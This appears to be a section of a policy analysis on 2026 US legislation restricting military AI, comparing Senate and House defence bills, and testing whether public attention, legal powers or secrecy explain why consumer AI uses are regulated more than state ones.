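A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks that a rapid rewrite posed to American troops and their allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described how an obscure policy document had become central to the argument in Washington over AI and bombing.

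The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest public one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a revision without releasing it. The 2024 law requires it to notify the defence committees, not the public, and NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex.

Meanwhile the Pentagon is organising its forces around autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. Follow-up guidance two months later set near-term deadlines for firming up the plans (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

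### Six Senate bills

In May and June 2026, senators introduced six bills on military AI, timed for the Senate's work on the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027. Most of the sponsors are Democrats, but Republican Tom Cotton co-sponsored one of the bills. The table draws on Just Security's comparison.

| Sponsors | Approach | Notable duties | Exceptions and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Certification and testing | Test systems throughout their life and sort them by how much human judgment they need | Exempts some weapons that the secretary finds "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives |
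| Schiff | Accountability | Name a responsible commander and test weapons in places with a realistic civilian presence | Concerns weapons, and may miss separate software that recommends targets |
| Slotkin | Bans | Keep AI out of three kinds of decision or activity | Lets the secretary waive one ban, and doesn't require training for operators |
| Gillibrand | Governance and security | Keep audit records and send uncertain outputs to a person for further review | Allows late notice to Congress if immediate disclosure would endanger national security |
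| Kelly | Human responsibility | Train operators, design weapons that people can understand and keep targeting records | Doesn't state how much time an operator needs for a decision |
| Kelly and Cotton | Effects on personnel | Assess how AI affects operators' skills and performance | Mainly orders an assessment, and restricts little |

The bills would largely forbid the same things. They would keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, stop the military from using it to monitor or target people in the United States, and bar lethal force without human judgment. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill consists almost entirely of these three bans. This makes it easier to understand than the others, and perhaps easier to pass, but it would leave most military uses of AI as they are.

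Slotkin's bill also sets a standard through its exception: the secretary could waive the ban on autonomous lethal force in "extraordinary circumstances", but only if the system makes no more errors than trained people doing the same job. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Maven isn't an autonomous weapon and has surely improved since then, but a weapon with that record could not qualify for the waiver. Choosing a fair test would be difficult, because a system that outperforms people in a desert might do much worse in a snowstorm.

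The bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed has a more generous exception. A weapon can be exempt from some legal and review requirements if the secretary finds it safer and more reliable than the alternatives and a person supervises it continuously. Congress must receive notice of each weapon's planned use and can object, but legislators would have to judge the secretary's safety claim without the review that would normally test it.

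### Who answers for an engagement

Senator Adam Schiff's bill goes furthest in naming who is responsible. As Schiff introduced it, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) would require the Pentagon to identify an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed to choosing the target. The bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon, who could be several levels above the people who launch it and may know little about a particular strike.

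The bill would also restrict weapons that lose contact with their operators to attacking targets that an authorised person had already selected. An operator could select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank in general. If the enemy jammed the signal of the drone searching the valley, the drone could not attack any tanks it then discovered. This would protect civilians whom the drone might mistake for soldiers. It would also have a military disadvantage, because armies want autonomous weapons partly so that they can keep fighting when an enemy jams their communications.

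Schiff's bill defines autonomous weapons more broadly than the directive does. The directive covers weapons that can select and engage targets, while the bill covers those that can "identify, select, or engage" them. Taken literally, the "or" means the bill would cover a weapon that finds targets by itself but leaves the firing to a person. But the bill applies to weapon systems, so the Pentagon could argue that it doesn't cover a separate planning platform such as Maven.

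One clause of the bill addresses the weakness of executive rules by requiring weapons to comply with the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI as they stood on 1 January 2025. A defense secretary could still revise the principles, but would have to publish the changes 30 days before they took effect, and weapons would still have to meet the earlier version. Congress would in effect turn an executive rule into a statute without drafting new principles.

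None of the six bills fully defines meaningful human control. Senator Mark Kelly's comes closest, because it requires commanders and operators to understand the situation in which they use a weapon. But it doesn't specify how many targets one person can properly check in an hour. An officer who had ten seconds to review each of 300 recommendations would formally control every strike but have very little chance to notice a mistake.

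According to Just Security, the bills also concentrate on the decision to use force and neglect the work leading up to it. AI may have sorted the satellite images, mapped people's daily movements and proposed the target before an officer sees anything. An error at any of these stages could look like established fact by the time the officer decides. None of the bills systematically requires the Pentagon to assess how an AI system could affect civilians before using it.

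### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 NDAA, S. 4784, on 10 June 2026. The draft's framework for autonomous weapons and military AI largely follows the Coons and Reed bill and takes substantial parts from Kelly's. The Republican majority accepted the framework into the base text, according to the Arms Control Association, so restrictions on military AI had support beyond the Democrats who proposed most of the separate bills.

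The committee approved S. 4784 by 18 votes to 9. Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026) lists Gillibrand, Kelly and Slotkin among the nine opponents, all Democrats. Their votes are weak evidence of their views on the AI sections, because the bill also authorises about $1.15 trillion in defence spending. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly had even added a provision on human authority over lethal force.

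The draft keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but spells out more of what it requires. People would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and stop it from using force. Weapons would also need records of how they selected their targets and a fail-safe that returns control to a person. The Pentagon would have to sort weapons and targeting software into two tiers of risk and set a level of human judgment for each. Since the framework covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, it could apply to systems like Maven that the directive mostly leaves out.

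The law would require the Pentagon's test office to check that a system works as expected in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. Proposed budget cuts at that office could make this testing difficult. Operators would also need training in how to question and override the AI's recommendations.

The draft would create a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help one military service avoid a problem that another has already had. But its value would depend on what people report. An operator will probably notice that a drone has crashed, but may never learn that the software mistook a family's car for a military vehicle.

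The draft bans AI from any decision to start a nuclear launch or detonation, which is a much firmer rule than the 2025 policy statement. It doesn't include Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, so AI could still help planners choose targets. A president with only a few minutes to decide whether to launch might depend heavily on options that AI had helped prepare.

The draft is stricter than Slotkin's bill on lethal force, because it drops the waiver, but weaker on surveillance. It prohibits some uses of AI to monitor people in the United States, but the Arms Control Association found its protections less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. Vague wording would cause more trouble in surveillance rules than in battlefield rules, because people under secret surveillance seldom know enough to challenge the surveillance.

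S. 4784 also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, and it would create a command for robotics and autonomous systems. The Arms Control Association concluded that the committee had largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. These provisions are consistent with the bill's provisions on testing, since legislators who want more of these weapons can reasonably also want them tested. Together, they show that the committee was trying to control the spread of autonomous weapons, not to prevent it.

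If Congress enacted the framework as drafted, federal statutes would probably restrict military AI in more detail than civilian agencies' AI, for which Congress has left most of the rules to the White House budget office. That would contradict the complaint's prediction that military use would face the fewest restrictions.

### The House bill and the final text

The House's version leaves more decisions to the Pentagon. As Just Security described the bill shortly before the vote, section 1524 orders an update of Directive 3000.09. The updated directive would have to cover AI that materially influences decisions on the use of force, including software that only makes recommendations, and include rules on testing, training, human intervention and record-keeping. The secretary would decide what those rules required, and a later secretary might be able to weaken them without breaking the law.

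Section 1502 of the House bill would set up a programme for reporting incidents and weaknesses in military AI, similar in purpose to the Senate's repository. Representative Sara Jacobs championed both of these sections. Section 1089 mostly enables the use of unmanned systems. It requires a Pentagon group to write doctrine for using them, and its only safety requirement is compliance with existing rules.

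The House passed its bill in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212, largely on party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked S. 4784 on 14 July in protest at the administration's handling of the war with Iran, a dispute unrelated to the bill's AI sections (CBS News, 2026, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still had only the Senate committee's version to compare with the bill the House had passed.

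The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged negotiators to put strong safeguards in the final law. By early December, the negotiators seemed close to agreeing on the NDAA as a whole. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said on 3 December that the bill had "come together" well enough to pass if it could be attached to another bill, according to Rosenberg and Rainey's *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (2026). He planned to combine it with the temporary funding that the government needed by 11 December.

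That plan was still uncertain on 7 December. House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). The same package might also renew a warrantless surveillance power that had expired in June, so Congress could restore that power in the same law that limits the military's use of AI to watch Americans.

The NDAA for 2027 had not become law, and no final text appears to have been public, so it isn't possible to tell which of the AI sections survived the negotiations. Just Security predicted in July that Congress would very likely enact at least some of the safeguards, and the overlap between the House and Senate versions makes that plausible. Incident reporting and an instruction to update the directive look like the easiest parts to agree on. The Senate's bans are less certain, because the House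 bill apparently has no equivalent.

### The UN decision of November 2026

Even a strict American law would bind only the United States. The Congressional Research Service notes that some senior US defence leaders argue the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. An international agreement could weaken that argument if the main military powers joined it and other countries could check that they complied.

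On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. They gave experts two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

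The Geneva talks work by consensus, so any participating government can block a result. Because the talks concern weapons, the rules might not cover surveillance by intelligence agencies or software that recommends targets. The governments did not decide whether the experts' text will be legally binding.

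## Does public attention explain the pattern?

In the spring of 2026, senators introduced six bills on military AI within months of the Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic. For years before that, Congress had mostly asked the Pentagon for reports. Public attention is one possible explanation for the change. Lawmakers can deal with only a few problems at a time, and they may choose the ones that voters and journalists are already talking about. If so, AI laws concentrate on consumer harms because people see those harms and hardly ever see what an intelligence service does with AI.

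### Kingdon's streams and Birkland's focusing events

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon set out the best-known theory of how problems reach lawmakers. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises the theory as three separate streams in policymaking: the problems that compete for attention, the solutions that people inside and outside government have developed, and the political conditions of the moment. A problem gets onto the agenda when the three come together during a brief opening, which Kingdon called a policy window. "Policy entrepreneurs", people who invest time and money in changing the agenda, help by connecting their preferred solution to the problem.

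Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that a solution may have to exist before lawmakers notice the problem, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out the options. A senator who already has a draft bill when a scandal breaks has a large advantage over one who starts writing that week.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines the events that open these windows. It defines a potential focusing event as sudden and fairly rare, and as either harming a particular place or group or revealing the possibility of greater harm later. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at almost the same time. An oil spill meets all these conditions. A faulty target list on a classified network does not meet the last condition, because officials would know about it long before the public did.

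Kingdon's theory is easy to apply after the fact, since anyone who knows that a law passed can conclude that a policy window was open. DeLeo and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that researchers used Kingdon's terms without defining them the same way. Little of this research concerns the military. In DeLeo and colleagues' own count of 334 articles from 2014 to 2022, health, governance and the environment made up 65%, and defence was not among the six most common subjects.

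A fair test therefore needs predictions. The theory implies that lawmakers will act soonest when:

- the victims are visible, and the public learns of the harm when lawmakers do;
- the blame falls on someone in particular, such as one company;
- a bill or an existing statute is ready to copy;
- both parties can gain from acting.

The theory would be weaker if a law passed without most of these conditions, or if a case met them all and produced no law.

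### How chatbots reached the agenda

Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, according to AlgeriaTech.

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, had died by suicide before Setzer, in November 2023, after extensive use of Character.AI, according to Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026). Her family sued almost two years later, in September 2025. In Birkland's terms, the lawsuits were the focusing events, not the deaths. A lawsuit makes a private loss public on a particular day, names a company, and gives reporters court documents to quote.

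New York legislators passed the first law on companion chatbots in May 2025, about seven months after Garcia sued. It took effect on 5 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025). California's governor signed a similar law, SB 243, on 13 October. MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* attributes the California law to concern raised by a few prominent lawsuits and media investigations.

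Youth and consumer advocates also acted as policy entrepreneurs. Pluribus News' *Calls for guardrails on AI companions grow louder* (2025) reports that they were already discussing bills for 2026 with lawmakers in other states. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) reports that by early 2026 legislators in 34 states had introduced chatbot bills, 53% of them from Democrats and 46% from Republicans.

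The lawsuits influenced the content of these bills as well as their timing. The Future of Privacy Forum counted 13 lawsuits, most of them from parents, and found that many bills addressed the same complaints, such as missing age checks and features that make users emotionally dependent. But most of the bills' safety measures apply only after a user has expressed distress, and none of the bills required a chatbot to end a dangerous conversation automatically.

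### How much did legislators copy?

According to Brennen, most of the chatbot laws passed in the first half of 2026, in both Republican- and Democratic-controlled states, build on California's and New York's. They require warnings that the chatbot isn't human, and measures against self-harm and sexual content involving minors. The parties still disagree about parents' role, and Republican-supported bills are more likely to include strict age checks and parental supervision.

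The Future of Privacy Forum, which uses a wider definition of chatbot laws, includes New Hampshire and Utah among the states that passed them in 2025. Republicans controlled both, so Republican states did not simply follow Democratic ones.

Legislators also borrowed definitions of chatbots, but they didn't all copy the same text. California's law defines a chatbot by whether it can simulate a relationship, while New York's defines it by how it behaves, such as whether it remembers a user between sessions or starts emotional conversations. The Future of Privacy Forum found eleven approaches to the definition.

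Idaho's law shows how hard it is to tell whether one state has copied another. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) says the law closely follows Nebraska's model, while IAPP's *A view from DC* calls it "unique". Idaho's legislature passed its bill in early April, before Nebraska enacted its own on 14 April, so if Idaho did copy Nebraska, it copied a proposal that no state had yet tried out.

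Comparing the texts could settle such disagreements, but no one appears to have published a comparison for the 2026 chatbot bills. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,804 earlier state and federal bills with three model bills from the software company Workday, a civil rights group, and the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model laws for legislators. It counted a bill as "highly similar" if at least ten sentences from a model bill closely matched its text. At most 25 bills, or about 1.4%, met that test.

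Legislators therefore rarely copied those three models wholesale between January 2023 and April 2025. The test would miss a legislator who rewrote a borrowed idea or copied another state's bill. For chatbots, the ready-made solution seems to have been a short list of duties that each legislature could put in its own words.

The chatbot case meets all four conditions, but other causes may have contributed. Hayden reports that ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 500 million to more than 900 million in about a year, and that three in four teenagers have used chatbots. Legislators might have acted on a product that popular even without lawsuits. The Trump administration also exempted child safety from its campaign against state AI laws, which made child safety a safer subject for state legislation than most.

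Attention also didn't determine how strict the laws would be. In the same year that California's governor signed SB 243, he vetoed the LEAD for Kids Act, a stricter bill on children's chatbots, according to Engine.

### Deepfakes and laws without victims

Deepfakes meet the same conditions. Victims can show a court the fake image, the person who posted it is an obvious culprit, and legislators can often amend an existing statute. Tennessee, for example, already protected people's names, photographs and likenesses from commercial use. According to Hayden, its 2024 ELVIS Act extended that protection to their voices.

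Attention to deepfakes also rose when one would expect, in a presidential election year. Pham and colleagues sorted the bills by topic and found that the share on synthetic content, which includes deepfakes, rose from 17.8% in 2023 to 32.9% in 2024, then fell to 21.6% in the first months of 2025. Over the same periods, the share on law enforcement, mostly face recognition and other biometric technologies, fell from 12.2% to 4.3%, then rose to 6.2%.

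The number of law enforcement bills fell only slightly in 2024, so most of the drop in their share came from growth in other topics. The drop is therefore weak evidence that deepfakes pushed police technology off the agenda.

Laws on the most advanced AI models are harder to explain with this theory. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at catastrophes that haven't happened, so there are no victims to point to, and no sudden event preceded the laws. California's law covers incidents that could kill more than fifty people or cause over a billion dollars in damage, according to *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Visible victims may help a law spread quickly in both Republican and Democratic states, but the first few states may act without them.

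Limits on automated pricing have also spread without a disaster. Brennen reports that Democratic-controlled Connecticut and Republican-controlled Nebraska both passed them in 2026. Prices affect nearly everyone, so a harm can apparently become visible because it is common as well as because it is shocking.

### Do voters care less about state uses?

Recent surveys don't support the idea that legislators neglect government uses of AI because voters don't mind them. One is a poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, which published it in *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026). ITIF, a technology think tank, published another in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports on a third, by Gallup and the Special Competitive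 Studies Project.

| Source | When and who | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | 6–8 March 2026, 2,200 US adults | Whether military policy should "require a human operator to approve the use of lethal force" by AI systems | 73% said yes, definitely or probably |
| ARI | Same poll | Trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance without abusing it or violating Americans' rights | About 60% had little or no trust |
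| ITIF | 25 February 2026, 1,976 US adults | Whether to research or deploy AI-controlled weapons | 49% supported research without deployment, and 21% favoured deployment |
| Gallup | 2025, US adults | Developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries | 48% opposed and 39% in favour |

The wording probably affected some of these answers, since asking whether a machine can "kill a target" without approval invites people to say no. ARI also campaigns for limits on AI, though the polling firm Morning Consult ran its survey. Axios reports that Americans' views in the Gallup survey changed when they were asked to suppose that another country was building such weapons. A politician who wants to restrict chatbots for children doesn't have to answer an objection about rival countries.

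These questions measure what people prefer, not how much they care. Someone can want a human to approve every military strike and still vote based on grocery prices. A better test would ask the same people to rank the importance of limits on chatbots, police AI and military AI. Even that would capture only part of what Kingdon meant by the national mood, which is more than the results of opinion polls, as Hudson notes in *National Mood*.

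Pollsters may also ask about state uses less often. The main sections of Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, cover chatbots, smart devices, search summaries and opinions on AI's impact. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is one exception, covering the military as well as daily life, education and health care.

The ITIF and ARI polls ran within two weeks of each other, while the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was in the news. Pollsters seem to have asked about military AI because it had become a story. The better-supported answer is therefore that pollsters ask about state uses less often, although this rests on a handful of polls. It also means that legislators who look to polls for guidance will find little on state uses until something has gone wrong.

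### Which subjects divide the parties?

The public doesn't yet associate AI regulation as a whole with either party. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than President Trump, 24% answered "about the same" on AI regulation, more than on any other issue. The figure was 22% among both Democrats and Republicans.

Legislators' views on particular uses differ much more. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. They asked for which uses the risks of AI outweighed the benefits:

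| Use of AI | Democrats who saw more risk | Republicans who saw more risk |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised recommendations, such as on social media | 53% | 48% |
| Police use | 51% | 18% |
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

This fits the prediction that consumer harms are easier for both parties to act on. But only about 2% of the legislators contacted responded, and they did so before ChatGPT existed.

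Legislators' votes show a less clear pattern. In 2021 Colorado's legislature passed a consumer law on insurers' use of AI, with the vote split along party lines. In 2022 it restricted face recognition by police and schools, with some Republican support. Jacobson and colleagues point out that all six academics who gave evidence supported the 2022 bill, and that covering schools as well as police kept the debate from becoming an ordinary argument about crime.

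Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature went further in 2019, when it voted unanimously to open the algorithms used in pretrial risk assessment to public inspection. Legislators had heard about a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. As with chatbots, a lawsuit helped persuade sceptics, but in Idaho the state was the one using the algorithm. (The bail industry, whose business the assessments threatened, also helped draft the bill.)

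Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* that Democratic and liberal lawmakers were more likely to support consumer protection bills on AI. Consumer harms as a group therefore don't attract support from both parties, although harms to children do. The subject a sponsor attaches to a bill can matter as much as whether it targets the public or private sector.

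Media coverage may strengthen these differences. Jacobson and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Shaikh and Moran, which found that left-leaning outlets were more likely to emphasise the risks of face recognition, while right-leaning outlets were more likely to promote its security benefits and warn about abuses by authoritarian governments abroad. This finding concerns emphasis, so testing whether attention drives legislation would require comparing counts of stories about chatbots, police AI and military AI with the dates when legislators introduced bills.

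The change in AI legislation over time gives the attention theory some support. According to Jacobson and colleagues, much early state legislation concerned the public sector's use of AI, though legislators were already turning their attention to private companies. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the AI systems in the news included face recognition and risk scores, which police and courts used. Afterwards, millions of people had a company's AI on their phones.

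### Why did earlier reports on military AI change so little?

The dispute over "any lawful use" of Anthropic's models fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well. It was sudden, the public and most of Congress learned the details at the same time, and it pointed to future harms, though nobody had yet been hurt. Senate bills followed within months.

Earlier events had far less effect. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's Maven targeting system, and Google decided not to renew the contract. That summer Congress passed a defence policy law that set up a commission to study AI and national security but imposed no restrictions. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* published its investigation of Lavender, the Israeli targeting system. The next defence policy law still set no standard for targeting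 software.

A lack of ready-made text can't explain the difference. In 2026, senators drew on the Pentagon's weapons directive and its ethical principles for AI, and they could have done so in 2024. Timing can't explain it either, because the Lavender investigation also appeared shortly before the committees drafted the annual defence bill.

The two cases had different victims and different politics. The people on Lavender's lists lived in Gaza and couldn't vote in American elections. Its user was a foreign army that Congress couldn't regulate directly, and programmers, analysts and commanders shared responsibility. In 2026, the possible victims included Americans under surveillance. The dispute was between two named opponents, a defense secretary and a company, and Democrats could use it to criticise a Republican administration.

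That explanation is plausible, but it relies on only a few cases and on hindsight. The United States was also at war with Iran by the time senators introduced their bills, and the military was using more capable AI than in 2024. Either change might have led to some of the bills even without the dispute.

The theory also predicts that military bills will be harder to pass than chatbot bills, because the parties disagree more about weapons. None of the six Senate bills had become law by early December, while 14 states had passed chatbot laws by July. But the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted much of the Democrats' framework, which was unexpected given the survey of legislators.

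### Exemptions that came before the debate

A lack of public attention can explain why lawmakers overlook military AI, but it is a much weaker explanation for why they exempt it, since they have to consider military AI to write an exemption.

The AI Act's exemption for military AI was already in the original proposal of April 2021, before ChatGPT existed and before any scandal had drawn voters' attention to the subject.

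Low public attention can't explain why the 2021 proposal exempted armies but put duties on welfare offices, police and migration authorities, because few voters were following any of these subjects. Low attention may still have made the military exemption easier, since governments could settle it among themselves, although civil liberties groups published objections in 2022 and the European Parliament resisted in the final talks.

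The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved a state use of algorithms, is also a problem for the theory. It had thousands of identifiable victims, an obvious culprit and enough public attention to bring down a cabinet, yet parliament's first response on algorithms was a motion rather than a binding law.

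## Do legal powers and secrecy explain the pattern?

The division of legal powers may explain some of the gap more simply than public attention does. In the United States, state legislatures pass most AI laws but have almost no power over the armed forces, the intelligence agencies or federal immigration officers. Congress has that power but passes few AI laws of any kind. A combined count of state and federal laws will therefore include many restrictions on companies and few on the military, whatever legislators care about.

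Legal powers explain only part of the pattern. If they explained all of it, US states would restrict companies and their own agencies about equally, since they can regulate both, and Congress would restrict the military as readily as companies. Neither is fully true. Secrecy and the executive's own interests may also matter.

### Why a US state can't regulate federal agents

States may not directly regulate the federal government's operations or discriminate against it. Courts derive this rule, called intergovernmental immunity, from the Supremacy Clause, the part of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme. Unlike preemption, the immunity applies even when no federal law displaces the state's. States can regulate federal agencies only if Congress clearly agrees to let them.

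California tested this doctrine in September 2025, when it passed the No Vigilantes Act in response to federal immigration raids. The act required most plainclothes law enforcement officers, including federal ones, to display their agency and a name or badge number. Officers who deliberately broke the rule could face criminal charges. The federal government sued, and a district judge declined to block the rule because the government hadn't shown that it would interfere with federal operations.

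A federal appeals court temporarily reversed that result on 22 April 2026. In *United States of America v. State of California*, Bennett (2026) wrote for the three judges that the district judge had asked the wrong question. A state may not directly regulate federal operations at all, however small the burden and even if the state's own officers carry the same one. States can still apply general rules to things that any citizen might do, such as turning at a street corner, but only governments arrest people.

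The ruling blocks the law only during the full appeal, which could take months, according to Bloomberg Government's *California ICE Identification Law Blocked During Full Appeal* (2026). But the ruling relies on Supreme Court decisions going back to 1819, so it is a fairly good guide to how courts would treat a similar law on AI. If Massachusetts, for example, extended its court-order rule for police face recognition searches to federal immigration officers, a court would probably block the extension.

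Bennett notes that states can impose many laws on federal contractors that they couldn't impose on the federal government itself. A company that sells face recognition to immigration officers might therefore have to obey a state's general rules on collecting photographs. A state law that banned the company from serving those officers would be much harder to defend in court. In 2022 the same appeals court ruled against California's ban on private immigration detention centres, because the ban would have let the state override federal decisions about detention.

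Federal immunity from state law explains why US states have no laws on how the Pentagon or the CIA uses AI, but not why states restrict private conduct more often than their own agencies, over which they have full authority. It also doesn't explain why California exempted AI built only for federal security customers from its law on training data, since that law binds developers rather than agencies.

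### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

Federal pressure might also have influenced which private and public uses the states regulate. President Trump signed an executive order against "onerous" state AI laws on 11 December 2025, after Congress had failed to preempt them. The text, Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives federal agencies several ways to put pressure on the states:

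- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of state laws that conflict with the president's policy of "minimally burdensome" regulation.
- States with laws on that list would lose some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
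- Two of the president's advisers were to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. It directed the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to models' truthful outputs.

Section 8(b) lists three subjects that the draft federal law should leave to the states: child safety, most rules on data centres and computing infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The president's advisers could add others.

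These exceptions apply only to the draft federal law. The order's sections on lawsuits and funding contain no such list, so as written, the order would let the task force sue over a state's chatbot law for children or its rules for its own police. Legislators can't rule out such suits from the text, but they seem unlikely. The order's introduction calls for a framework that protects children, and a suit over a state's own purchases would be hard to reconcile with a policy meant to help AI companies innovate.

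If states simply moved to subjects that the White House had marked as safe, they should have passed more laws on their own agencies as well as more on children, because there was also an exception for state governments' own use of AI.

The order also shows how counts of federal documents can mislead. AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* labels the order as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector. That is correct, because the order directs federal officials, but it restricts no agency's use of AI, and its purpose is to remove restrictions on companies.

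### Did the order change what states passed?

Brennen argues that federal pressure may have helped shift state laws during 2026 towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection. The order had named child safety and data centres as subjects for the states, so legislators could expect less federal pressure there. Brennen adds that both would probably have attracted plenty of attention anyway.

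The figures only partly support the idea that the federal order's exceptions shaped state legislation. States had passed 28 data centre laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 27 by the same date in 2025. The content of these laws changed more, from tax breaks towards restrictions, but local anger about electricity bills could explain that without the order. Consumer protection legislation grew even though the order didn't list it as an exception. State governments' own use of AI was listed but isn't among Brennen's main trends.

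Colorado's experience fits the pressure theory better. The president criticised the state's law on algorithmic discrimination by name in the order, and Colorado legislators cut the law back considerably in 2026. But they had been arguing over it for years, and companies had opposed it long before the president did.

If the threat to broadband money had worked, one would expect the states with the most to lose to have passed the fewest AI laws, but whether they did depends on how California is counted. As of 1 July, states that had passed an AI law in 2026 had an average of $742 million in funding from the programme, compared with $921 million for states that hadn't. The second group included California, which was still in session and almost certain to pass AI laws. Moving California alone to the first group reverses the result, to $874 million for states with new laws and $780 million for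 those without.

Party control shows no clear effect either. About 61% of the states under full Republican control had passed an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control. Brennen concludes that no simple pattern is visible yet. The order may help explain why fewer states had passed AI laws than a year earlier, but it seems to have done little to steer states away from legislating on government uses in particular.

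### How committees divide the subject in Congress

Congress can regulate companies, civilian agencies and the military, but rarely in the same bill. Each chamber sends a bill to the committee responsible for its subject. In the House, the Energy and Commerce Committee handles interstate commerce and consumer protection, the Armed Services Committee handles the Pentagon, and separate committees oversee the civilian agencies and intelligence.

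A bill that covers several subjects may need to pass through several committees. The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), for example, went to both the Judiciary Committee and the Intelligence Committee, each of which considers the parts in its own area. Each added committee gives a bill another place to stall, so a sponsor has good reason to leave rules for the military or intelligence agencies out of a bill on AI companies.

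Congressional committees draft some security legislation themselves. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was an "original bill", meaning the committee wrote it rather than receiving it from a senator. Members outside the committee can propose amendments later, but they have less influence over the first draft and see less of the secret information behind it.

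Individual legislators' bills show the division. Representative Sara Jacobs helped write a bill on AI companies, championed two sections on military AI in the House defence bill, and co-sponsored the surveillance bill. Senator Adam Schiff wrote the MONITOR Act on the most advanced AI models, and UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI* describes his separate bill to limit the Pentagon's use of AI. Both legislators evidently care about consumer and state uses of AI, but they address them in separate bills because of how Congress works.

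The boundary is not fixed. The Congressional Record contains a proposal on sharing information about AI security risks, offered as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill. In the House, a proposal with a nearly identical title, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), went to the Judiciary Committee as an ordinary bill. The Senate text refers to antitrust law, which is a Judiciary subject and may limit how far competing companies can share information. A determined sponsor can therefore choose between amending the defence bill and introducing an ordinary bill.

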